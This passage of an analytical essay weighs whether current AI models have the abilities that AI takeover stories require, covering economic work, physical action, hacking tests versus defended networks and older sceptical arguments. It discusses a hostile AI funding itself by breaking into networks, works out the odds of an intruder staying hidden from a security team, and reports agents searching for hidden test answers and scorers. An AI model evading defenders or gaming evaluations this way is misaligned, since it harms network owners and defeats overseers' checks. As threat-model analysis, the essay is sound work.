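These scores seem to conflict with the claim that Astra can do a week's work. But the tasks were different, and much of METR's test consists of software problems whose answers a computer can check. Safety filters also lowered Opus 5.5's and Astra's GDPx scores, and Astra would have come first without the three fields where the filters interfered. The companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they have some reason to show that models need more training. These factors don't seem enough to explain a score of zero in law.

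Opus 5.5 cost about $51 per attempt and succeeded 12% of the time, so each completed task cost nearly $430. An employer would also have to pay someone to check which attempts had succeeded.

AI has changed programming much more than law, but even in programming it has increased coding more than the release or use of software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Someone still has to decide what a program should do and check that it works, and users have to want it.

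A hostile AI wouldn't need to be good at every kind of work to get money. A model that can break into company networks might steal it. Low average scores across the economy are good evidence that AI can't yet replace most workers, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could pay for a few data centres.

### Physical action

None of Bostrom's six abilities involves handling physical objects. RAND's list of requirements includes both control of physical systems and machines that keep running without people. The tests of hacking, mathematics and persuasion all take place on computers. Cooling Tower comes closest to the physical world because it represents the technology that operates industrial equipment. But an intruder who can switch a pump on and off may still be unable to replace it when it breaks.

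Models are also getting better at designing objects. Live Science mentions demonstrations in which GPT-6 Astra wrote code for three-dimensional designs and laid out circuit boards. Someone else still has to manufacture the boards, so Naam's point about depending on a chip factory and its suppliers still applies.

Robots can already do some physical work unaided. Driverless cars carry passengers through ordinary traffic, and machines move goods around warehouses that people have laid out for them. But people clean and repair the cars, maintain the roads and keep the electricity on. To do without people, an AI would need machines that could do all of this, including repairing one another after unexpected failures, and the ability to drive is little evidence that machines can.

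This is the largest gap between what current systems can do and what the endings of the extinction stories require, though it matters less for a takeover in which people keep doing the work.

### Why a high score isn't power

In a test, a model usually has a clear goal and permission to try, and no one interferes. Someone using the same ability in the real world has to get access to the target and deal with people trying to stop them. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's reminder that an attacker would first have to get into a network, then avoid or outpace any security team watching it.

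If the security team had a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, the chance of staying hidden for *t* hours would be 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>. GPT-6 Astra, which typically takes 42.6 hours, would escape notice about 11% of the time, even though it solved the network in every run it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra, which takes 15.4 hours, would escape notice about 45% of the time. The 5% is invented, and a real intruder would be easier to spot at some moments than at others. But a model that scores the same as its predecessor on a test without defenders could succeed about four times as often against a network that has them.

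Defenders can use the same technology to find flaws in their own systems and repair them before anyone else discovers them. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, which would reduce the attacker's advantage in speed. He also expects models with abilities like Astra's to become openly available during 2027, since open models lag four to six months behind the best models. That would give many more people a dangerous tool, but it would also make it harder for any one AI to be the world's only powerful hacker.

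Tests can also make models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than its Zero Energy results show, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The outage harmed people who depend on those services, but disrupting them doesn't demonstrate the ability to run the department.

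### Rechecking what the sceptics said

Several sceptical arguments about superintelligence mix claims about what intelligence can do in principle with claims about what AI could do at the time, and the latter go out of date.

Pinker's box of gadgets was a fair description of the AI people used in 2018, when programs that played Go couldn't translate a letter, and he still defended it in 2022. Since then a single general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, has solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, broken into AISI's hardest network, and come third on a test of chip design, biology and other professional work. It is now much harder to maintain that each new ability needs its own machine. Pinker could reply that a model that is brilliant at mathematics but scores zero in law is still a box of gadgets, and he would have a point about how uneven its abilities are.

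Pinker also said that a thinker has to test explanations and can't just read the whole internet. The Zero Energy models did test explanations, and what they learned about that network wasn't on the internet. So he was right about how a thinker gets knowledge, but he was mistaken if he thought an AI couldn't get it the same way.

Müller and Cannon's 2021 example of a harmless Go program that ignores everything beyond the board also no longer fits many current agents, which often look for options outside their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for hidden answers in METR's tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face searched for a scorer. In both cases, the systems looked for other ways to achieve their goals without first needing to evaluate whether those goals were good, a combination that Müller and Cannon found hard to believe.

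Confident predictions on the other side have failed as well. The sudden leap from village idiot to Einstein that Yudkowsky predicted didn't happen, and if Naam is right, forecasters have overestimated how quickly AI would take on real work. But AISI, which has tested these systems since 2023 and had no obvious reason to play them down, underestimated what they would do by the end of the year. The argument by Blake Richards and his co-authors that a superintelligence would long depend on people has held up better than most, since none of these measurements shows a model that could do without people.
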